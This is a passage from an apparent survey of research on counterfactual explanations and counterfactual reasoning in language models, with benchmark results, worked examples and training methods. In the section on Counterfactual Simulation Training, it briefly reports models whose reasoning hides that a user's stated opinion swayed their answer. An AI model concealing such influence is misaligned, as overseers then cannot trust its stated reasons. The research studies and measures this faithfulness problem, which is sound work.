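Testing edits and trying again seem to matter far more than feedback, although the researchers emphasise feedback. The average flip rate rises from 40% with a single request to 75% with revisions but no feedback. Written critiques raise it only to 78%. Pointing OLMo to randomly chosen words gives an average of 80%, slightly better than pointing it to the words that SHAP rates as most important. The single request comes from another method with its own prompt, so some of the rise from 40% to 75% may be due to wording.

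Stopping at the first success is important because OLMo sometimes turned a valid edit back into an invalid one when the researchers let the revisions continue. Similarity to the original also fell faster after the fourth revision, so they suggest three or four revisions for people who need edits to stay close. Written critiques were also slower than BERT's confidence. On the news articles, OLMo took 17.9 hours with critiques and 7.3 hours with BERT's confidence.

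### What a successful test establishes

Once an edit passes the test, the counterfactual is true of the model's behaviour, apart from any randomness in its answers. Kalyvas and colleagues similarly describe counterfactuals that models write about themselves as useful evidence of behaviour, but not direct access to the models' internal reasoning.

However, this knowledge comes from testing the edits, not from the model's insight into itself. A program that changed words at random and kept only the successful edits would produce equally true statements, though it would need many more attempts. iFlip shows that the method requires little self-knowledge. OLMo cannot introspect on BERT, yet with written critiques, 98.4% of its edits to film reviews changed BERT's label.

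The result also applies only to the model tested. When Wang and colleagues gave the same edited reviews to RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, 93.1% of them changed its label. Most of the edits evidently relied on what both models treat as positive or negative, but some worked only on BERT. A bank that updates its loan model would therefore need to retest its old counterfactuals.

The test does not require an edit to be minimal. A system that stopped at the first successful edit would accept the largest house on the grid, the kind of counterfactual that Mayne and colleagues call trivially valid.

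Sampling more minimal edits would not reliably solve this. Small edits succeed mainly for houses that are already close to the decision boundary, so for a house farther away, every try could fail unless the model starts proposing larger changes. About 20% of the minimal edits to houses were valid, but 14 tries would give a 95% chance of success only if each try had an independent 20% chance for every house.

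Further tests can find a smaller edit than one that already works. Suppose the model suggests changing a reading of 135 to 110, and the clinician confirms that it answers "high risk" at 135 and "low risk" at 110. She then tries readings in between. The model answers "low risk" at 122 and 128, then "high risk" at 131 and 129. After these four queries, she knows that 128 is the closest reading below 135 that gets "low risk", provided that the answer switches only once between 110 and 135. With several features or free text, there is no single scale to search along, so the search may need to be much larger.

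### Rewarding explanations for mentioning what mattered

Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers hardly improved its edits, so Mayne and colleagues asked whether this weakness is a fundamental limitation of language models. Researchers can test this more directly through training, by observing how a model responds to a changed input and rewarding explanations that match its response.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit, the model answers "to be helpful". When the researchers insert the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers "to take credit". Nothing else in the question changed, so the insertion must have caused the new answer,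 and an honest explanation of that answer should mention "secretly".

If the insertion had left the answer unchanged, the explanation should not mention it. The reward covers both cases:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion did not change the answer | 0 | 1 |

For each question, the model writes 16 explanations of its answer, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Half the examples contain an insertion that changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion earns only half the possible reward.

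The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on two kinds of insertion: a single, mostly neutral word at a random position, and a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion.

Training raised the correlations from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on hints. If a model makes both kinds of error equally often, a correlation of 0.664 means that its explanation is right about the insertion in 83% of cases. The trained models also did well on question sets they had not trained on, with a best result of 0.691.

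Cheah and colleagues also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked directly whether an insertion had changed their answer. This worked about as well on familiar types of question, but the models still didn't mention the insertion in their explanations. Detecting an influence and reporting it without being asked seem to be partly separate skills. An exact comparison is difficult because the paper gives the same two hint scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, which may be a copying error.

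The skill transferred poorly between the two kinds of insertion. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints, equivalent to being right about 59% of the time. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help either model with inserted words.

Training also made explanations shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. The researchers interpret this as caution, since a short explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident. But a short explanation may also leave out other reasons a reader would want to know. The reward covers only the inserted word or hint, so an explanation can earn the full reward and still be wrong about everything else.

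### Rewarding reasoning that makes a model predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, work with the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their method rewards this reasoning if it helps a second language model, called the simulator, to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Each round of training has five steps, though the first happens only once:

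1. The researchers create pairs of questions. In one version of the method, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the changed question omits it. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
2. The model answers both questions and writes out its reasoning.
3. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning counts as faithful.
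4. The model rewrites unfaithful reasoning, for instance to state that the cue influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answers no, and its reasoning mentions her opinion but not its influence on the answer. After training, the model still answers no, but writes that people would typically consider eating the doughnut unacceptable and that it will adjust its response to her view. The training discourages the model from hiding that it follows cues, but not from following them.

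For the cues, the researchers score the simulator by

√(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues correctly dismissed).

A simulator scores 0 if it always predicts influence or always predicts no influence. Across four sets of questions on logic, ethics and law, training raised the scores for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 percentage points. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of influential cues before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the harmless ones.

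Asking for honest reasoning was less effective than training. Even with the best prompt, which described the simulation test, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points lower than it did after training. Having the model rewrite its reasoning was also about five times faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only reasoning that the model produces by itself.

The effect carried over to cues that the models had not seen in training, but only if the cues suggested an answer. Training barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. All scores below are percentages for general knowledge questions.

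| Model and cues | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new cues for an answer | 35 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B, new cues for an answer | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B, cues for an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |

The larger model was no easier to predict at first but gained more from training.

The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote the changed questions. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, and on two of the four sets of questions the improvement came from changes in the trained model's answers, not from more informative reasoning. Training on cues did not improve results on these broader questions, and training on the broader questions did not improve results on cues. This may be because acknowledging a cue is a fairly narrow skill. The reasoning only has to indicate whether one known factor mattered,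 whereas the answer to a related question may depend on anything the model has learned about the subject.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success with transfer. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to judge whether particular edits to ordinary prompts would change their behaviour, and both models also became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer. A model with this skill could screen its own candidate edits. But if the edited input can be run, running it takes little compute and gives a more reliable answer.

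### From better explanations to minimal counterfactuals

Neither Cheah and colleagues nor Hase and Potts asked their trained models to write counterfactuals. In both studies, the researchers' procedures produced the changed inputs, and the models only had to explain their answers. A model might learn to report that a teacher's opinion influenced its answer and still be wrong about the blood pressure at which its answer would change.

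A direct test would repeat the house task with trained models. Researchers could also train models on the task itself, with a reward of 0 for an invalid edit and 1 minus the excess distance for a valid one. The nearest counterfactual would earn the full reward, and the largest house on the grid would earn much less.

Such training could move the model's decision boundary as well as change its explanations. Suppose a model keeps proposing 5,000 sq ft when its answer changes at 4,500. It could earn the full reward by learning to propose 4,500, or by learning to value only houses of at least 5,000 sq ft above $1,500,000. In the second case, its counterfactuals would become accurate because its valuations had changed to match them.

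Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Before training, they determined which insertions changed each model's answers, and they did not update these labels afterwards, so some of the measured gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. Hase and Potts partly guard against such drift by including many of the model's existing answers to the changed questions in its training data. Reinforcement learning on counterfactual questions about programs avoids the problem, because training the model does not change what the program returns.

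## Counterfactual questions about programs that can be run

Running a program again with a different input, and everything else unchanged, shows what it would have returned, so the correct answer to this kind of counterfactual question does not depend on any language model. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from such questions and found that models that trace ordinary code almost perfectly often get them wrong.

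This task and the explanations in the previous sections are both called "counterfactual", so a claim that language models are "bad at counterfactuals" may refer to either. They require different things, and some models do well at one and badly at the other.

### Abduction, intervention and prediction

Vashishtha and colleagues take their definition of counterfactual reasoning from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divides it into three steps:

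1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the values that were hidden.
2. Intervention: change the input and keep the hidden values as they were.
3. Prediction: work out what follows.

One of the paper's programs takes a number x and draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If x is greater than 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

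Suppose the program returned −4 when x was 10. What would it have returned if x had been 20? Since 10 is not above 15, the program must have computed r − 10, so r was 6. If x had been 20 and r had still been 6, the program would have multiplied x by r and returned 120, because 20 is above 15 and 6 is not below 5.

Running the program again with x = 20 would not answer the question, because the program would draw a new r and could return 22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 or 160. Of these, only 120 is consistent with the earlier result of −4. The researchers can check the answer by reusing the seed, a starting number that makes the program draw the same r again.

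Sometimes the observation fits several hidden values. Vashishtha and colleagues create such cases by having the program return only the remainder after dividing its result by some number. If the program above returned its result modulo 3, the observed output would have been 2 instead of −4. (Python measures the remainder from the next lower multiple of 3, which is −6.) Both r = 3 and r = 6 give that output when x is 10. When x is 20, r = 3 gives 23, which leaves a remainder of 2, and r = 6 gives 120, which leaves 0. The correct answer is therefore the set {2, 0}.

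In general, if f(x, r) is the program's output and we observed y for input x, the possible outputs for a new input x′ are

{ f(x′, r) : f(x, r) = y }.

The condition on the right is the abduction step, since it keeps only the hidden values that fit the observation. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* had already set out basic definitions and results for treating a program as a causal model in this way.

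Vashishtha and colleagues score answers in two ways. Exact match requires all the right answers and no wrong ones. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. A model that answered only 0 to the last question would score 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1.

### Questions that need no abduction

If the question states that r was 6, the model doesn't have to infer anything from the −4. It only has to trace the program with x = 20 and r = 6. Vashishtha and colleagues call this an interventional question, and they made one from each of their counterfactual questions by revealing the hidden values.

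The distinction comes from Pearl's "ladder of causation", which the paper explains with a garden sprinkler. On the lowest rung, association, we ask whether the grass would be dry if we found the sprinkler off. On the second, intervention, we ask whether it would be dry if we made sure the sprinkler was off. On the third, we know that the sprinkler was on and the grass is wet, and ask whether the grass would have been dry if the sprinkler had been off. To answer this last question, we have to consider what else was true that day, such as whether it rained.

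According to Vashishtha and colleagues, many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning test only intervention, the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder. In one, GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, which gives 100 instead of 89. The task is unfamiliar, but the model does not have to infer anything hidden from an earlier outcome.

Other researchers use "counterfactual" more broadly. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes the difficulty of a counterfactual question as recognising that a premise has changed and reasoning coherently under the new one. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into identifying the causal variables, building a graph of how they affect each other, identifying the change, and working out its outcome. Neither description has a separate step for abduction, which is inferring hidden values from what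 happened, so a model could do well on tests designed along these lines and still fail at it.

### Results on four kinds of program

The main benchmark has four sets of 480 to 575 questions each:

- short programs with if-else conditions, like the one above
- longer programs with conditions nested more deeply
- programs with while loops
- programs with three hidden values, some with simple for loops

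The table shows exact-match scores in per cent, averaged over three attempts at each question. The last three models were trained to reason at length.

| Model | If-else | Long if-else | While loops | Three hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 9.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 28.7 | 4.0 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 4.4 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
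| QwQ 32B | 54.9 | 73.0 | 58.5 | 41.3 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 63.1 | 47.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 42.3 |

According to the paper's summary, reasoning models such as QwQ 32B and o4-mini are nearly perfect on the interventional questions but answer fewer than half of the counterfactual ones correctly. In the table, this is true only for the programs with three hidden values. On the other three sets, both models answer more than half of the counterfactual questions correctly, and o4-mini answers at least 74% correctly.

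Six of the seven models did better on the long if-else programs than on the short ones, so longer code does not explain why the questions are hard. The short programs are hard partly because the model must list every possible answer. GPT-4o's F1 score on them is 50.6%, about twice its exact-match score, so it often found some of the answers but not all.

One of the paper's while-loop questions shows why models that do not reason at length struggle with loops. The program keeps two running totals and loops x times, with a counter that starts at 0. On each pass, it adds r and the counter to the first total, adds twice the counter to the second, and subtracts 5 from the first total if it is now larger than the second. At the end, it adds the two totals, divides the sum by 5 and rounds down. The program returned 36 for x = 10, and the model has to say what it would have returned for x = 8.

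No simple equation gives r, because r affects how often the program subtracts 5. Going through the loop with different values shows that only r = 9 produces 36. With r = 9 and eight passes, the program would have returned 23. A mistake in any pass can lead to the wrong r. When r is given, the model has to go through the loop only once. Models without lengthy reasoning can score over 70% on that version, but mostly score below 10% when r is hidden.

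o4-mini is far ahead of GPT-4o on every set except the programs with three hidden values, where the two are practically level. In one of these questions, the program returns (x + r₁) × (r₁ + r₂ × r₃) unless x equals r₁. It returned 3,640 for x = 16, and the question is what it would have returned for x = 18 with the same hidden values. The answer is 3,920 if those values were 10, 10 and 13, but 3,848 if they were 19, 5 and 17. The question gives no range for the hidden values, so a thorough model might lose the exact match by including answers that fit the observation but rely on values outside the range the researchers had in mind. This could explain o4-mini's low score, although the published figures aren't detailed enough to check.

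The abstract reports a drop of 25% to 40% from interventional to counterfactual questions for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. If o4-mini scores close to 100% on the interventional programs, as the paper suggests, its drop is only about 10 points on long if-else programs, around 25 on short ones and on while loops, and nearly 60 with three hidden values. Failed abduction may not be the only cause, because revealing the hidden values also leaves only one correct answer where there could otherwise be several.

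### The same test in word problems

Vashishtha and colleagues also wrote school maths problems with a hidden quantity. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each. The caterer takes 14% off the price of the trays and adds an unstated service fee for each tray, bringing the total to $353.88. The task is to work out what 11 trays would have cost.

The intended solution first finds the fee. Six trays cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88 after the discount, which leaves $3 in fees, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78. The interventional version of the problem states the $0.50 fee.

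The table shows accuracy in per cent on both versions.

| Model | Hidden value revealed | Hidden value withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1 | 82.2 |

Every model does worse when it has to infer the hidden value, but the larger models do far better on the word problems than on the programs. Llama 3.3 70B solves 82% of the word problems, compared with 4% of the while loops and 22% of the short if-else programs.

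Ravi's problem can be solved without abduction. Both the discounted price and the fee are proportional to the number of trays, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives $648.78 without working out the fee. Other problems in the set have a flat fee, so this shortcut fails on them. The paper does not report results for each type of hidden quantity, so it is unclear how many correct answers came from inferring the hidden quantity.

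### How the reasoning fails

Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and identified three common patterns in the failures:

- Listing every possible hidden value. The model tries r = 0, r = 1, r = 2 and so on, tracing the program each time.
- Assuming a value. In one example, a model sets r to 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex, and then calculates from there.
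- Splitting the problem into too many cases. The model divides the possible values of r into cases and then subdivides those, without getting any closer to an answer.

A model that assumes a value skips abduction. In the first program above, a model that assumed r = 3 would output 23 instead of 120, even though r = 3 could not have produced the −4.

To measure such problems, the researchers had o4-mini grade each piece of reasoning from 1 to 5 for planning and for execution. The planning score reflects whether the model being tested first works backwards to the hidden value and then forwards to the new result. The execution score reflects whether it traces the code and calculates correctly.

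Larger Qwen 2.5 models scored higher on execution on all four sets, but not on planning. The 7B model scored higher on planning than the 32B model on three of the sets, and than the 72B model on two. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size improves its calculation but not its abduction.

The grading instructions make this conclusion less certain than it sounds. Solutions get the top planning score only if they set up an equation for r, and the lowest if they start by listing possible values without first using the observed result to narrow them down. But r is between 2 and 8, so listing all seven values and keeping those that give −4 is a good way to do abduction, and it is hard to see a better one for the while-loop question above. A larger model could therefore get a low planning score for a method that works.

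But the word problems also provide some evidence that larger models handle hidden values better. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy with the hidden value withheld is 49% of its accuracy with the value revealed. This proportion rises with every increase in model size, to 55%, 65%, 83% and 92% for the 72B model. Some of the rise may come from shortcuts like the one in Ravi's problem.

Such disagreements are hard to settle because there is no widely adopted framework for defining or measuring abduction in language models, according to the survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026). The survey also divides abduction into two stages, generating possible explanations and choosing between them, which existing tests do not distinguish well. The question about the remainder after division by 3 mostly tests the first stage, since the correct answer includes every hidden value that fits.

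### Training on worked solutions and on rewards

Programs can supply an almost unlimited number of training questions with reliable answers. Vashishtha and colleagues used such questions to compare two ways of training Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. Both methods used only questions about short if-else programs.

The first method was fine-tuning on worked solutions. R1 Distill Qwen 32B wrote solutions to 5,500 questions, making up to eight attempts at each until it reached the correct answer, and the smaller models learned to reproduce its reasoning. The second method was reinforcement learning, which used no worked solutions. A model attempted each question 24 times, and training made the attempts with exactly the right set of answers more likely.

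The table gives exact-match scores in per cent.

| Model | Training | If-else | Long if-else | While loops | Three hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 5.3 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 1.5B | Worked solutions | 44.4 | 32.0 | 2.4 | 20.7 |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 39.6 | 4.2 | 25.2 |
| 3B | None | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.7 | 11.1 |
| 3B | Worked solutions | 53.2 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 21.6 |
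| 3B | Reinforcement learning | 55.2 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 35.9 |
| 7B | None | 13.9 | 28.2 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| 7B | Worked solutions | 59.0 | 41.7 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| 7B | Reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 8.1 | 36.3 |

Training on worked solutions greatly improved results on the kind of program seen in training and helped with longer ones. The gains were smaller with three hidden values, and on while loops the 3B and 7B models got slightly worse. The teacher model, R1 Distill Qwen 32B, answers 63% of the while-loop questions correctly, so its ability was not the limit. The smaller models evidently learned how it handles if-else programs, but not a method they could apply to loops.

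Reinforcement learning improved every model on all four sets of programs. The gains carried over from code to word problems, where all three models became more accurate. Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave no such benefit. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model matched or beat the untrained 32B model on all four sets.

On while loops, though, that meant a score of just 8.1%. The trained models received the highest planning scores but often traced the loops incorrectly. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught them to look for the hidden value first, without making them much better at the long calculation needed to find it.

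In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found clearer limits to reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen 2.5 models with 3B, 7B and 32B parameters descriptions of networks of ten yes-or-no variables, including the exact probabilities with which some variables affect others. To answer a counterfactual question, a model had to infer the likely hidden conditions from one observed value, change another variable, and calculate a new probability to within 0.01.

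When Lu and colleagues trained and tested models on the same type of counterfactual question, reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning at every model size. When they tested the models on a different type of question, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning from 7B upwards. The 3B model failed to reason successfully before or after training, and eventually stopped working through the probabilities. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning helps only if a model can already solve some of the problems, because otherwise it has few successes to learn from.

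The two studies make slightly different comparisons, because Lu and colleagues' main fine-tuning method used final answers without worked solutions. Their tasks also differ in difficulty. Before training, the 3B model already answered 12% of Vashishtha and colleagues' short if-else questions correctly, which may have given reinforcement learning enough correct answers to build on.

### Templates, shortcuts and newer models

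There seem to be no results on *Executable Counterfactuals* for the strongest models of 2026, and no published critique specific to this benchmark. However, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be cautious about any benchmark that fills in public templates.

Clarke and colleagues examined CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect on all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Its questions can often be answered from simple cues in the text. For one type, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it doesn't affect it. For another type, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the answer.

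The researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as a question's length, its first few numbers and whether it contains certain words. The forest answered 87% of new questions correctly, compared with 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. When the researchers deleted the description of which variables affect which, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance without the numbers needed to work out an answer.

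Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned the generator's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. This explanation fits less well with their results on "deterministic counterfactuals", where fixed rules determine the outcome. The random forest scored 48.6% on these questions, no better than chance. GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.4% when allowed to reason, but only about 70% and 72% without reasoning. The models may have found subtler patterns than the random forest could use, but genuine reasoning about the rules would also explain why thinking for longer helped so much.

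The same models did very badly on another benchmark, CounterBench, which asks yes-or-no counterfactual questions about variables with made-up names. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% and 52.1% with reasoning, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 48.6%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' success on CLadder does not generalise.

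However, several generations of progress would probably have improved scores on a real reasoning task. Vashishtha and colleagues describe CounterBench's questions as giving all the relevant information, so answering them should not even require abduction. Since every model scores at chance and a classifier that uses surface features does not, the problem may be how the questions are worded or how the benchmark defines a correct answer.

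*Executable Counterfactuals*, like CLadder, has patterns that future models might learn, because each of its evaluation sets comes from only three or four templates and the researchers planned to release the code and data. Guessing would help less than on CLadder, because the answers are numbers or sets of numbers instead of yes or no. Testing models on loops after training them on if-else programs also offers some protection. For public benchmarks, Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same data, but Vashishtha and colleagues report no such comparison.

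### How the task differs from explaining one's own decisions

A question about a program states the new input and asks for the output. A model that explains its own decision starts from the output it is supposed to reach and has to find an input. The tasks also differ in four other ways:

| | Question about a program | A model's counterfactual about its own decision |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | A hidden value | The model's own decision rule |
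| What counts as correct | The output, or set of outputs, for the new input | Any edited input that gets the intended label |
| Who checks | Anyone who runs the program | The same model, in a new session |
| Does the smallest change matter? | No, the question fixes the change | Yes, if the explanation is to locate the decision boundary |

In the first case, the model is given the whole rule, so if it gets −4 wrong, it has failed to work backwards through code it can read. When the 60-year-old patient's clinician asks what would change a "high risk" rating, the model has no such code. If it had a program that returned "high risk" for any blood pressure above 128, proposing 128 would be trivial.

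Asking a model to rewrite a maths problem so that its own answer changes falls partly between the two tasks, because the problem has a correct answer but the edit's validity depends on the model's answer.

Failure at one task therefore does not prove failure at the other, as results for two of the models show. Llama 3.3 70B's edits to film reviews changed its own label 94% of the time, but it correctly answered only 4% of the questions about while loops. R1 Distill Qwen 32B correctly answered 63% of those questions, but only 10.5% of its minimal edits changed its own answer on Mayne and colleagues' income task.

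A better comparison would have models search for an input, as an SCE requires, but show them the full decision rule. Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *The Path Not Taken*, using 445 Python programs. They gave each model a program and an input, and asked it to change the input so that the program would run a part of the code it had skipped before. They then ran the program on the new input to check whether that part ran.

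With one attempt per question, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 84% to 94% of cases, depending on which of three collections the programs came from. Grok-4 did about as well, GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 77% to 83%, and Llama 3.3 70B in about half. These results suggest that working out which input would change the outcome is not the main obstacle for stronger models, at least when they can read the rule.

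Hasanov and colleagues did not require the change to be small. In the program with the hidden r, a model could move from the "15 or less" branch to the other by changing x to 16 or to 1,000,000. Starting from an existing input still made the task harder. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Mini for any suitable input without showing it the original, its success rate with one attempt per question rose from 77% to 93% on one collection.

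The models could also find an input that redirected a program without being able to say exactly how the program ran. On the most complex programs, Llama 3.3 70B found such an input 51% of the time but never correctly listed all the lines the program would run on the original input.

### Rewriting a story without changing its causes

*CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, applies Pearl's three steps to ordinary prose. A model reads a short story and rewrites it as if one event had been different. It should keep the background facts that the story implies, make the change, and then alter only what the change would have affected. The hidden circumstances must stay the same, as in a question about a program, but the output is a rewritten text that somebody has to judge, as in a textual counterfactual.

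In one story, an exceptionally high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the steel fractures during forging. Raghavan and colleagues asked what would have happened if it had not fractured. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the carbon content was within optimal limits, so the steel was ductile and withstood the forging. The researchers counted this as wrong because an event cannot alter its own causes. In their sample answer, the carbon content is still high and the steel is still brittle, but it survives.

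A test of textual counterfactuals would treat these two versions alike. If a classifier had labelled the original story as an accident report, either rewrite could change the label and so be valid. A test of minimality might score the researchers' version higher because it changes fewer words, but it would not check whether the causes had stayed the same.

The benchmark contains 2,377 stories. GPT-5.4 Pro rewrote 55.7% of them correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Gemma 27B, a much smaller open model, reached 48.5%. A rewrite failed if it contained any of five kinds of error:

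- changing something that the altered event would not have affected
- leaving something unchanged that it would have affected
- using the wrong connecting word, such as "because" where the new story needs "despite"
- moving a quantity in the wrong direction
- changing a background fact that the story only implies

All the models were prone to the first kind of error, as in the steel story. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that models rely on associations in their training data, where steel that survives forging tends to have a suitable carbon content.

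Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the request. Someone asked to rewrite a story so that an alloy doesn't fracture might naturally add a reason for its survival. The researchers worded each question in three ways and found little difference in the results, which they take as evidence that the models understood the questions. But none of the three wordings included an instruction to leave earlier events unchanged.

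In another story, a narrator hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise for a morning ceremony. Asked to rewrite the story with plenty of parking all morning, GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. The researchers marked this wrong, reasoning that a morning ceremony would require an early departure anyway, though many readers would probably accept the model's answer.

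Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each rewrite met the criteria, including its own rewrites, and it was stricter than human experts. On a sample of 100 rewrites, its verdict matched the majority of three experts 77 times, though the experts all agreed with each other on only 65. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, it rejected a rewrite that the majority accepted. The experts approved 67 of the 100 rewrites and the judge approved 48, so the models' scores might be considerably higher with human judges.

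Answers are even harder to judge when a question has no single set of facts to preserve. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Half of the score comes from a checklist for each question. For the other half, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims about causes and effects and checks whether the answer's text clearly supports each link. An answer that states its reasoning explicitly can score well on this second half even if the causes it describes would not have had those effects.

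## What a flip rate counts and who judges the label

Running a program shows what it would have returned, but someone has to read a rewritten film review and label it positive or negative. Researchers report a flip rate, the share of inputs whose label changes after an edit. They use the term for several different quantities, so a flip rate of 80% is a success in some studies and a serious failure in others.

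The meaning of a flip rate depends on whether the edit was meant to change the label, and on whether the label is a model's prediction or the true label (the one a competent person would give).

| | Model's prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Edit meant to change the label | Does the counterfactual change the model's answer? High is good. | Does the new text belong to another class? High is good. |
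| Edit meant to keep the label | Does rewording change the model's answer? High is bad. | Did the rewording change the correct answer by accident? High is bad. |

### An example of each kind

In tests of self-explanations, a flip is a change in the model's own prediction. For example, Llama 2 70B replaced a candidate's biology degree with one in computer science and then accepted the candidate, which counts as one flip.

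People who make training data need the true label to change. They add edited texts with new labels to a training set so that a classifier learns which details matter. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a science and technology news item about an email scam aimed at a police chief. In the edited version, the scam targets Manchester United's ticketing director, and the new label is sports. If readers would not consider the edited text a sports story, the classifier is trained on a wrong label.

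*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guard models, which check whether a chatbot's replies are safe, on edits that should not change the label. One guard model gave the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. This flip is an error because both replies are harmless refusals.

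The remaining kind of flip rate measures the quality of the edits, not the model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces and paraphrases to exam questions to see how much models' scores would fall. They first checked whether the correct answers still held by having a language model review 100 examples of each kind of edit on each set of questions, and three experts review smaller samples of the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information.

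In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) score how often a model gives the expected label, whether or not that label should have changed, so a higher score is always better. In one test, they edited records of AI agents' work so that each record either met or violated a set of rules. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 15 of the 16 records edited to meet the rules, but on only 11 of the 16 edited to violate them.

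Some edits, such as Hong and Roth's changes to yes-or-no questions, are not meant to produce a particular label. The model's answer changed 35% of the time when they added background facts and 53% of the time when they overturned an assumption in the question, but neither rate is good or bad in itself.

### Validity and LFR on the same review

Let f be the model whose decision needs explaining, x′ᵢ the edited version of text i, and y′ᵢ the label that the edit should produce. Then

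validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ],

where the sum runs over all N edited texts and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In work on training data, the label flip rate, or LFR, is

LFR = (1/N) Σ 1[J(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where yᵢ is the true label of the original text and J(x′ᵢ) is a judge's label for the edited one. The judge may be a person or another model.

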